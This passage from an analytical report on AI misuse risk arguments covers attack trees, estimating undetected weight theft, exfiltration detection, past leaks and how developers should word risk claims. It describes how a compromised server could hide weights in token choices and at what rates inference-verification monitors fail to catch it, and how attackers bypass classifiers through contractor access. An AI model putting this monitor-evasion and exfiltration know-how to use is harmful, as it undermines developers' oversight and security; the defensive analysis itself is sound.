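Anthropic's February list had a gap of this kind, because it omitted the contractor platforms where the biological classifiers were off. Constantin reports that in August, Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

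Omitting one route from the tree can make the conclusion wrong, even if the estimates for jailbreaks, exemptions and theft are all correct. In the invented example, if an attacker could also get unrestricted access by taking a contractor job, with $5,000 in expenses, the cheapest attack would cost $5,000 instead of $1.5m. All four classes of attacker could afford that, so the argument would cover none of them.

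Mowshowitz makes a related point about the contractor failure. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. Schneier found the same pattern in an email encryption program. People worried about the length of its keys, when it was far easier to record what a user typed. A developer that spends most of its testing budget on jailbreaks should ask whether there is an easier way in.

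To find missing attacks, Schneier recommends giving the tree to another person, who adds any they can think of, and repeating this if necessary over several months. He accepts that the analyst may still forget something. For a hosted model, the readers should include staff who run the contractor platforms, cloud partnerships and customer accounts, because they know about access that the safeguards and security teams may never see.

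Anthropic knows what the redacted variant is and can include it in its own analysis, but outside readers cannot tell whether it is the cheapest route. They can work out only an upper limit on the price of the cheapest attack from the other seven. An independent reviewer with access to the full list could say whether the redacted variant changes the result without revealing what it is.

A writer who uses probabilities can add an entry for routes that nobody has found yet. Its size will be a rough guess, though past discoveries give some basis for it. If a developer has found two unlisted routes in the past year, a figure close to zero would be hard to defend. For example, if the known routes give a class of attackers a 1% yearly chance of getting unrestricted help and the writer allows 4% for unknown ones, the total is about 5%, assuming independence. Most of that risk comes from routes that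 are not in the tree.

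## Gathering evidence that the weights have not been stolen

An attack tree that includes secondary spread needs an estimate of how likely someone is to steal the weights. A developer would like to lower that estimate by pointing out that nobody has found a theft. The developer also has reason to look for evidence because a deployment claim requires that nobody already has a copy, and good security only makes the weights hard to steal from now on.

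### How much silence is worth

Silence is weak evidence if the developer would probably have missed a theft. Let *p* be the chance of a theft before considering the evidence, and *d* the chance that the developer would have noticed one. If alarms never go off by mistake, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

P(theft | no alarm) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With a 10% prior chance of theft and a 50% chance of detecting it, the chance that the weights were stolen, given that no theft was detected, is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. Against a top state, the chance of detection might be only 10%. The result is then 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 9.1%, so detecting no theft barely lowers the estimate. To get below 1%, the developer would have to detect about 91% of thefts.

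The risk of theft next year adds to this. If there is a 9.1% chance that a state already has a copy and a 10% chance that it steals one next year, the chance that it has a copy by the end of that year is 1 − 0.909 × 0.9, or about 18%.

A developer can estimate *d* by staging thefts and counting how many its staff catch. If they catch five out of ten, the best estimate is 50%, but the usual 95% range runs from 19% to 81%. Across that range, if staff detect no real theft, the chance that one has occurred is between 2.0% and 8.3%. Red teams imitate criminals better than they imitate states, so estimates of *d* for states will rest mostly on judgement.

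Adding another detector helps only if it catches thefts that the existing one misses. If two independent detectors each catch half of all thefts and neither has raised an alarm, a 10% prior probability of theft would fall to about 2.7%. If both depend on the same logs and the thief can erase those logs, the probability would fall only to 5.3%, the same as with one detector.

Outside readers hear only of thefts that the developer both notices and discloses. If the developer notices half of thefts and would disclose 80% of those, the reader's *d* is 40%, and the probability of theft after no disclosure is 6.3%. Legal duties to report a theft can raise the disclosure rate.

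A criminal who sells the weights will probably attract attention within months, so a year without signs of theft is more reassuring than a week. But a state that runs its copy on an isolated network might never do anything the developer could notice.

### Logs, decoys and tips

The table lists the main kinds of evidence. Each can miss different kinds of theft, so the writer needs a separate *d* for each class of attacker.

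| Evidence | Who it could expose | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs and two-person approval | Employees or stolen accounts acting outside normal work | Administrators who can change the logs; two employees working together |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anyone sending the whole file over the network | Anyone who carries out a drive |
| Decoy files | Intruders searching for the weights | Insiders who know which files are real |
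| Threat intelligence | Criminals who advertise or sell a copy | States that keep their copy secret |
| Inference verification | Anyone hiding weights in the model's answers | Anyone who copies the file directly |
| Fingerprints | Anyone who offers the stolen model to the public | Anyone who uses it privately |
| Outside evaluators with inside access | A developer that overlooks or withholds evidence | Thieves who left no trace in the developer's records |

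An access log records which account opened or copied a weight file, and when. Under two-person approval, a second employee has to agree before anyone gets access. A reviewer can then match every access to an approval and a reason, and treat any unmatched access as a possible theft.

Matching works poorly against an attacker with a valid account. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how intruders obtained credentials from Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The intruders used these credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts never went off.

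Logs also have to cover the whole period that the claim covers. A developer that deletes logs after 90 days has no record of who copied a year-old model in the week it was finished. The logs should be stored on a system that the administrators of the weight servers cannot alter, because otherwise a thief with their privileges could remove the evidence.

Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Until it meets that goal, a reviewer should ask which activities the records leave out.

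A decoy is a file that looks like the weights but that no honest employee has any reason to open, so opening it sets off an alarm. If an intruder finds three decoys alongside the real file and picks one of the four at random, there is a 75% chance that the intruder opens a decoy first. But an intruder who checks which file the serving software loads can go straight to the real one, and many engineers with access to the weights would already know which it is. The absence of alarms is therefore evidence mainly that outsiders in a hurry have not stolen the weights.

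Threat intelligence is information about what attackers are doing, from sources such as criminal forums, security firms or governments. It works best against attackers who need customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a growing market in stolen access to AI models, where some groups break in and others resell the access. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Such conspicuous thieves are fairly easy to find, but they steal accounts, which let them run a model at the victim's expense, whereas a gang that stole the weights would have to pay for its own computing.

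Tips can also come from people who know the intruders. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and used it regularly after that. The story came out because someone gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group was using the hosted model, and the report does not mention stolen weights. Members of a disciplined intelligence service would be much less likely to show a reporter what the service had obtained.

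### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data provides stronger evidence, because it can rule out some thefts even if no one would have recognised the thief. Sending a two-terabyte file takes about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes (MB) a second, and about 231 days at 100 kilobytes (kB) a second.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces two terabytes to half a terabyte. But sending data at the connection's full speed risks attracting attention, and using only a tenth of that speed to blend in with normal traffic makes the transfer take ten times as long.

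| What the thief sends | Limit of 10 MB a second | Limit of 100 kB a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, at the limit | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| Compressed copy, at the limit | 14 hours | 58 days |
| Full copy, at a tenth of the limit | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| Compressed copy, at a tenth of the limit | 5.8 days | 1.6 years |

With the lower limit, the developer can be confident for the first 58 days after training that not even the compressed copy has left through that connection. After that, it has to rely on its staff to spot unusual traffic, but it can also add up everything the connection has ever sent. If the total is 100 gigabytes (GB), a half-terabyte copy cannot have left through it, whatever method the thief used.

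Both arguments cover only the connections that the developer measures. Ten exits, each limited to 100 kB a second, could together carry the compressed copy in about six days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which an attacker compromises 10,000 servers and each leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights, too quickly for anyone to intervene. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving through all connections.

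Someone who carries the weights out on a drive avoids the limit altogether. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, and copying them at one gigabyte a second takes just over half an hour. To rule this out, the developer needs different evidence, such as disabled ports, searches at the door and an inventory that accounts for every drive, including discarded ones.

A slow leak can also take so long that the model loses its value before the theft is complete. Few thieves would want to wait 6.3 years for a model that free ones will probably overtake long before then. For a misuse argument, though, an outdated model is harmless only if it no longer helps anyone more than free models do.

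### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public chatbot has to send out large amounts of text, so its developer cannot set a very low limit on all outgoing data. A thief who controls the servers that run the model could hide the weights in the model's answers. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. When two tokens are about equally likely, the thief's software can pick one to encode a 0 or the other to encode a 1. The text looks normal to customers, but an accomplice with an ordinary account can collect answers and decode them.

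Rinberg and colleagues propose a check called inference verification (inference is the process of running a trained model). A model chooses tokens using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the developer fixes the seed for each answer, a separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same prompt and weights to find which token should have appeared at each point. A mismatch may be a sign of tampering. The check takes less computation than writing the answer did, because the trusted server can process the finished text all at once.

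Uncompromised servers also produce some mismatches, because tiny rounding differences between machines can reverse a near-tie between two tokens. A thief can hide a little data among these mismatches. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the thief could otherwise send. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends 1,000 GB a day, theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model compressed to half a terabyte would take about 100 days.

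Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, study a patient thief who leaves too little evidence in any single answer. Between 41% and 87% of the honest answers in their tests contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so a mismatch alone means little. Their monitor instead keeps a running score. In a simplified version, the score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by:

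1 + λ(A − q)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch (one where the two tokens were not nearly tied) and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how much each answer changes the score. With *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200, which would happen after six suspicious answers in a row. The full version averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious". The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs, as long as the prompts and serving system stay like those used to set it up.

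The monitor caught every simulated thief who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Thieves who know the seed can limit their changes to the closest ties, where honest mismatches are most common. On one 32-billion-parameter model, the monitor still caught all of these thieves when they hid 0.026 bits in each token. On another 30-billion-parameter model, it caught none of them within 250 answers, even when they hid 0.030 bits in each token.

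At 0.030 bits per token, sending two terabytes would take about 530 trillion tokens. A thief who controlled servers producing a trillion tokens a day would need about 530 days, or 130 days for the compressed copy. But a 256-bit key to another server would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens, and the thief might use it to reach the weights faster.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested an alarm based on the 2025 scheme. It missed every thief who did not know the seed and flagged all the honest traffic in the same comparison. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over many answers, so this result is stronger evidence against one way of raising the alarm than against rerunning answers.

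### Anthropic's verification prototype

Anthropic's October 2026 prototype, which checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights, runs on its production systems. While building it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which lets the receiving system detect any change made after signing. The company has found one glitch this way, which was extremely rare and harmless.

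Catching a rare fault is a good sign that the signing works, but it does not show how often the prototype would catch a thief who is trying to stay hidden. Anthropic has not published a detection rate. Signing alone would also miss a compromised server that altered the tokens before signing them. Another machine has to check the answer itself to catch that.

Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both research papers, but the roadmap does not specify whether the prototype uses the papers' method, how many answers it checks or whether it covers the models on partners' clouds. Anthropic has stopped calling the project "provable inference" because it thinks there are several ways to reach high assurance and the old name suggested a narrower approach.

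Even a perfect version would provide little evidence about most kinds of theft. If an engineer copies the weight file to a drive, or a thief takes a backup or a partner's copy, the hosted model still produces the right tokens and every check passes. So a long run of clean checks supports the claim that nobody has been altering the answers Anthropic checks, for example to smuggle out weights, but not the claim that all copies of the weights are still where they should be.

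### Recognising a stolen model from its answers

If a thief offers the model to other people, the developer may be able to recognise it by a fingerprint. One method is to train the model to give particular answers to a few secret, meaningless prompts. If there are five prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each answer independently, the chance that it gives all five is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

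The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists model identification among the techniques that can help researchers trace outputs and study how models spread. Developers are also testing identifiers in the weights, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. A developer could give each cloud partner a copy with a different identifier, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the partner that received it.

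A thief can try to remove a fingerprint with further training, so the developer should test whether it survives fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models. A model trained by distillation may pick up its teacher's style, so a similar style does not prove that anyone stole the weights. Matching responses to secret prompts are better evidence, because a distiller is unlikely to have sent those prompts to the teacher.

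A fingerprint works only if the developer can query the suspect model. It might expose a criminal who sells access on a website, but not a state laboratory that keeps its copy private. Checking every public model for fingerprints therefore lowers the estimated chance of a public leak but barely changes the estimated chance of a secret theft.

### What outside evaluators add

Evaluators who work inside the company can check whether the other evidence exists. They can compare the list of copies with the storage systems, pick access records at random and ask to see the approvals, and read the files on past security alerts. They might find a theft that the developer missed, but they are useful to an outside reader mainly because they make it harder for the developer to hide one.

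Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support their access and protect their independence. A reviewer should ask what these evaluators are allowed to see. Those who measure a model's abilities may never see the security logs, and even evaluators with access to the logs may lack the skills to investigate a break-in.

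### The public record of leaks and thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. Weights had leaked before then, however:

- **NovelAI, October 2022.** The company, which sells AI story writing and image generation, reported a break-in to its code repositories. The weights of its image model were soon circulating online.
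- **Meta, March 2023.** Meta had given the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week after the release, someone posted a download link on a public forum.
- **Mistral, January 2024.** An employee of one of the French company's early customers leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said that the copy carried a watermark.

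In the Meta and Mistral leaks, the files probably came from someone with permission to hold them, but the NovelAI case looks like theft. It is therefore safest to read the statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as being about the large general-purpose models it discusses.

All three leaks became known because the weights appeared in public. This record would not include a thief who kept a copy private, so it is better evidence about careless customers and people who publish what they take than about states.

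The closest case to a company later changing its account is that of Fireworks AI in autumn 2026. In its first notice, on 9 October, the company said that intruders had reached some internal keys but that there was no sign of leaked model data (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). On 9 November, it confirmed that the early October break-in had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, specifies that the affected material included incomplete model weights.

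These were customers' unfinished models at a hosting company, not a frontier developer's main weights, and access doesn't quite prove that the intruders kept a usable copy. But the case shows how quickly a finding of "no sign of theft" can go out of date. The company took a month to correct its first finding, and during that month a misuse argument that cited the October notice would have been wrong without anyone at the customer knowing. The investigation was still open in November. Criminals had also got in a second time, on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

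OpenAI's statement about one of its engineers has similar limits. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the criminal complaint, the engineer did not have permission to be near the room, but cameras had recorded the engineer there about six times in September. The room had no camera, so the company added one, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October.

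While the FBI was still investigating, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that this person had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The statement concerns only one person. It is strong evidence that this person did not steal the weights if the engineer had no way to reach them, but weak evidence if the engineer could have copied them without leaving a record in OpenAI's logs. A recorder is also better suited to stealing research ideas than weights, so the operation could have taken ideas even if OpenAI finds no sign that weights were stolen.

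### How to word the evidence

"We have no evidence that our weights have been stolen" would be true of a company that never looked. A useful statement gives the period, the copies and the attackers whom the developer would probably have noticed. For an imaginary developer, it might read:

> We found no sign that anyone copied the weights of Model X from our own training cluster, backups or customer-facing service between 1 March and 30 November 2026. We did not examine the copy on our partner's cloud. We estimate a 70% chance that we would have noticed a theft by an outside criminal group, and a 40% chance that we would have noticed one by an employee with access to the weights. We would probably not have noticed an operation that a state treated as a top priority.

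The period should begin when the first usable copy existed, which is often months before release. If the logs start later, the statement should mention the gap. It should also give the date of the last check, because it doesn't cover thefts after that date. The percentages need a source, such as the number of staged thefts that the developer's staff caught.

The statement in the example gives no information about the partner's cloud, so it cannot support a claim that no copy of Model X has been stolen from anywhere, however well it covers the other copies. The developer would have to get the partner's logs or limit the claim to the copies the statement covers.

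The developer should also specify in the argument how it will respond if a theft is discovered. Fixing the vulnerability would not restore the original claim, because the thief would still have a copy. The developer should withdraw the claim for the thief and for everyone who might plausibly receive a copy, then work out which version the thief has, which safeguards are in its weights and how much it adds to what free models offer. If anyone can download the weights, the combined bound may no longer cover any class of attacker.

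If the weights have been stolen, taking the hosted model offline would stop other people from misusing the service, but the thief could still use their copy. The classifiers on the hosted model may still be worth running to prevent misuse by others. But the developer can then claim only that its service adds little risk, not that attackers cannot get unrestricted help from the model.

The developer should also reassess its other models. If the thief got in through a system that also holds newer weights, the developer should treat those weights as possibly stolen until it has evidence that they were not. Even if the newer weights were stored elsewhere, a theft that went unnoticed for six months is a reason to lower every estimate of *d* that relied on the same monitoring.

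Suspected thefts are harder to handle than confirmed ones, because an investigation can take months and may never reach a firm answer. The developer can decide beforehand to suspend the claim once the estimated chance of theft passes a threshold, such as 20%. Without a threshold, people who want to keep selling the model will decide how much evidence is enough while that evidence is still coming in.

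## Writing the combined claim and dealing with excluded attackers

Once a developer has evidence about its safeguards, its security and past thefts, it has to write a claim that the evidence supports. Suppose an imaginary developer writes:

> Model X is robust against determined misuse.

The safeguards team might be thinking of novices who spent three weeks looking for jailbreaks and failed, while the security team has in mind a ten-person gang that could not get access to the weights. Both teams could have good evidence, and a reader still could not name one class of attacker that fails both to jailbreak the model and to get its weights.

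### Rewriting the claim step by step

The writer should fix the harm first, because it determines which attackers and tests are relevant. Suppose the developer chooses mass deaths from a known biological weapon. Results about cyberattacks then drop out on both routes. "Robust" also needs a measure, such as how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success, and a rise needs a baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, for example, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a developer used the free models of 2027 instead, the same model would seem to add less. The claim now reads:

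> Model X will raise an attacker's chance of causing mass deaths with a known biological weapon by at most one percentage point, compared with the internet and the best free model on 1 January 2027.

The term "an attacker" is still too vague. The developer could define Class A as groups of up to ten people with at most $1 million, no training in biology beyond an undergraduate degree, no state backing, and no member or helper who can get access to the weights. Red-teamers who imitated lone novices do not represent this class, so the developer has to repeat the tests with a larger team and budget or shrink Class A to lone novices. It cannot use the larger class for theft and the smaller one for jailbreaks, because the combined bound covers only attackers whom the developer stops on every route.

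The claim should also define "Model X" to include every file that would give a thief roughly the same abilities, such as backups, late training versions, fine-tuned versions and partners' copies, as well as every endpoint that contractors or staff use. If the developer has no evidence about one partner's copy and leaves it out, the risk remains, and the claim then depends on the assumption that nobody steals that copy.

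The period the claim covers is harder to set for theft than for hosted misuse. Hosted misuse ends when the developer switches the model off, but a copy stolen in December 2027 will still work in 2029. The claim therefore needs two end dates, one for protecting the weights and one for counting the harm from stolen copies. A retired model needs the same protection it had in service until the developer deletes every copy or freely available models surpass it.

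Secondary spread can go into the figure itself. Suppose the hosted model raises Class A's chance of success by 0.6 percentage points, and a leaked copy would raise it by ten. If the chance of a leak is 0.5% a year, the leak adds:

0.005 × 10 = 0.05 points

The total is about 0.65 points, so the claim holds for the first year. But this total is an average. In most years nothing leaks, and in a year with a leak every group in Class A could gain ten points at once, so the reader should see both the average and the ten-point figure.

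Finally, the developer has to name the attackers it excludes and state its position on them. The full claim might read:

> During 2027, Model X will raise a Class A group's chance of causing mass deaths with a known biological weapon by at most one percentage point over its chance using the internet and the best free model available on 1 January 2027. This claim covers every endpoint and copy in Annex 1, including our cloud partners' copies. It allows for a 0.5% chance that someone outside Class A steals the weights and the weights then leak. After a leak, the increase could be ten percentage points and would continue beyond 2027. We do not claim to stop state-backed teams, or anyone who can get access to the weights. Annex 2 sets out what we think they would gain and why we released the model anyway.

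A reviewer can check each part of the claim. For example, if someone finds a copy that Annex 1 doesn't list, the developer has to withdraw the claim until it has evidence about that copy.

### Anthropic's recommendations for the industry

The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's July 2026 policy are the best published model for such a claim. Anthropic asks a developer for one "strong argument" that certain people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". The class of attacker is therefore the same for both routes, and it widens as the harm gets worse.

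| Capability of the model | Attackers the argument should cover | Security that Anthropic suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside software and updates |
| Replacing scarce experts in the design of new weapons | Threat actors in general, including well-resourced ones | Roughly SL4 |
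| Automating research in key fields | All users, including those backed by top-tier states, and malicious staff with the most access | Roughly SL4, plus internal controls that bind even the chief executive |

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) says that deployment safeguards do not make a model safe if someone could steal or secretly copy it. The company wants security to scale with the consequences of a theft.

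The recommendations have weaknesses as a template. They give no number or baseline for "significantly more likely." "Product surfaces" is too narrow, because a platform where contractors rate answers is arguably not a product, so harm through it would count as neither product use nor theft. Only the recommendations for automated research mention internal tools with fewer restrictions, though the same gap exists for weapons.

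SL4 is also a poor fit for an argument that includes top-tier states. A state might well give top priority to stealing a model that automates AI research, and RAND designed SL5 for such operations. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Actors inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Until one exists, a developer cannot use this condition to exclude any state, and could need more than SL4 to meet it.

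### Testing the February 2026 conclusion

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that it met its own recommendation for known weapons, which covers individuals and relatively small teams on both routes.

Anthropic probably did meet the security measures that the recommendation lists, because ASL-3 goes well beyond precautions against opportunistic theft. The claim itself needs more support than those measures provide:

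| What the claim has to fix | What Anthropic had in February | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One definition of the class | Individuals and small teams on both routes, but its security excludes sophisticated insiders | An insider is an individual, so the theft evidence covers fewer people than the claim |
| The same harm | Known chemical and biological weapons on both routes | Met |
| The same period | Current risk, with no end date | Unclear how long a stolen copy counts |
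| Every copy and endpoint | Cloud platforms and exempt customers, but not contractor platforms | Not met |
| Secondary spread | A judgement that wide release of a stolen copy is unlikely | No estimate, and nothing on private handovers |
| Excluded attackers | Named, with no account of how they affect this claim | Partly met |

In the February report, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It can therefore tolerate a jailbreak that works for a day or that weakens the model. But a stolen copy provides lasting access to the full model, which is the most dangerous kind of help under that assumption, so theft matters more than Anthropic's discussion suggests.

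The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, about small teams that use ordinary customer accounts, have no help from an insider and never receive a stolen copy of the model. The risk may still have been small because few people attempt such attacks, but that is a different argument from claiming that the safeguards and security would stop them.

By August, Anthropic had found the contractor failure and raised its February risk rating. Mowshowitz notes that the industry-wide recommendations had not changed. Outsiders still could not check the part of the argument about theft. The August appendix on weight security lists ten controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request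 an outside review of these reports, but Constantin reports that it had not done so.

### Why the harm decides whether an exclusion matters

For known weapons, Anthropic most fears attackers with basic technical training. ASL-3 security should stop most of them from stealing the weights, and the states outside its scope can often make such weapons without a model. Apart from insiders and people who obtain weights that others stole, the risk bound therefore covers most of the attackers Anthropic fears.

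For new weapons, the attackers of concern are well-resourced teams and secret state programmes. The security target excludes any with state backing. It would cover a private team with $5 million only if the team had no insider and could not build zero-day attacks.

This mattered little in February, because Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not substantially help such programmes, so stealing it would have been of little use to them. That reason has since weakened. Constantin reports that, according to Anthropic's August report, its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the threshold for new weapons.

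Anthropic had reworded that threshold in May. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version requires more help from the model, which must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the threat more closely. Mowshowitz thinks expert substitution is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

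The recommendation of roughly SL4 applies only to models above the threshold. A model could therefore save a state programme months of work without falling under the recommendation, as long as the programme still needed its own leading specialist. A developer that thinks its model may significantly help excluded attackers can no longer say that excluding them is harmless, even if the model is below the threshold.

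The mismatch is greatest for automated research. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that this decision rested on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

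At this threshold, Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations include an argument that covers top-tier states and malicious employees. The security target it described in August excludes both. Anthropic never committed to following these recommendations unilaterally, so it has not broken a promise, but it cannot cite ASL-3 security as evidence that it meets them.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, so a writer has no published list of feared attackers to start from, although Anthropic asks governments to make cyberattacks one of four priority risks.

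### Options for an excluded attacker

A developer that cannot bring a class inside the bound has several options, and it can choose different ones for different classes.

| Option | Evidence it needs | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | None about the excluded class | The risk remains |
| Argue that the class gains little | Tests with people of that skill and a model without safeguards | Saving time or money is also a gain |
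| Argue that the class is unlikely to act | Past behaviour, intelligence and motives | A better model may change what the class attempts |
| Raise security | Tests and design limits that apply to that class | Slow, costly and perhaps impossible against top states |
| Limit or withhold the model | Proof that fewer copies and endpoints exist | The weights still exist |
| Point to rival or open models | A comparison with what the class can already use without safeguards | Every developer can point to the others |

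**Narrowing the claim** is always honest if the limit is stated with it. In February, Anthropic defined its category of known weapons as a threat from individuals or small groups with limited resources, so its "very low" rating did not cover a state that wanted such a weapon. Someone who saw only the category's name and the rating could easily miss that, so the limit should be in the same sentence as the conclusion.

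**Arguing that a class of attackers gains little** works best when the model is too weak to help anyone. Anthropic believes its less protected ASL-2 models add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them, an argument that covers both thieves and customers. In a trial on planning a biological weapon, people who used Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 1.7 times as high as people with only the internet, and people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. Both results were below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but the company was comfortable leaving only Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 protections.

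For stronger models, the developer's argument has to address particular attackers. Anthropic presumes that well-resourced groups get little help with known weapons because they could already make them. Mowshowitz mostly rejects this, arguing that making the task much easier still matters and that calling a group "well-resourced" comes close to assuming it can already succeed. A developer could answer the first point by testing expert teams with and without the model, and measuring how much time and money they save as well as whether they succeed.

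An argument that attackers are unlikely to act has to consider theft and harm separately. A state may be very likely to steal a model for its companies or armed forces but very unlikely to release a pathogen on purpose. The argument also has to cover accidents, because a pathogen could escape from a weapons programme even if the state never meant to use it.

The record of attempted misuse helps only a little. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes biological misuse and conventional weapons development among the activities the company disrupted, so some people do attempt these kinds of misuse. But Anthropic found them on its own service, and a state running a stolen copy of the model would not send requests through that service.

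A risk described as "unlikely" can also carry a large expected loss. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report put the high end of the probability of a catastrophe from a new weapon at about 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year. Mowshowitz thinks even that is too low. Anthropic quotes an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States alone. At 0.2% a year, an event of that size would have an expected cost of $32 billion a year. A model would be responsible for only part of this cost, and the developer has to estimate how much.

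**Raising security** is the only option that directly extends the bound on theft to another class of attackers, but it can delay a developer's research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model while it strengthened its defences against theft. This shows that a leading company can put security first for a while, but not which additional attackers the new defences would stop.

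Better API safeguards can make securing the weights more urgent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make theft comparatively more attractive. Suppose ten groups a year try to steal the weights, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If better classifiers push another ten groups towards theft, it rises to about 18%, even though security has not changed. The developer should therefore update its theft estimate whenever it closes another route.

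**Withholding a model** prevents attackers from using it as customers and can reduce the number of copies, but attackers could still steal the weights. Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2 outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but the weights still exist and staff still use the model. Limiting a model's release can protect even less if a public model has the same weights. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, but a thief could get the same weights by stealing the public model Fable 5.

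To close the theft route completely, a developer would have to delete the weights or never train the model. Anthropic committed to something close to this in the first version of its policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the current version, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause, apart from some commitments that depend on what competitors do.

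A misuse argument that points to a rival or open model needs tests of that model and the developer's own on the harm in question, with safeguards removed from both. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, but presents this as an opinion. A rival's closed model counts only if the attacker could use it without safeguards.

Even a good comparison can become circular. If five developers each have a 10% yearly chance of losing their weights to a state, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Each could argue that the theft of its own weights would add little, because the state will probably get a similar model from one of the others.

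If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because other models pose similar risks, its rules require it to compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to raise public awareness. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. A developer without such rules could adopt them, since they make it harder to use other models' risks as a routine excuse.

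Raising security is usually the strongest way to deal with insiders. An engineer with access to the weights may gain as much from them as a novice would, and free models are a poor substitute if the stolen model is much more capable. Requiring a second person to approve every access, or limiting outgoing data, helps more than estimating how many engineers are malicious.

### The objection that no deployment could pass

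Asking for a combined bound that includes a top state may seem pointless if nobody can keep weights from such a state. Anthropic raised a version of this objection when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online summary of its announcement, cites RAND's view that robust protection against state-level actors is "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community.

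RAND's 2024 finding was narrower than that wording suggests because it concerned SL5, not SL4. Treating all state attacks as impossible to stop would excuse a developer from defending against those it could stop.

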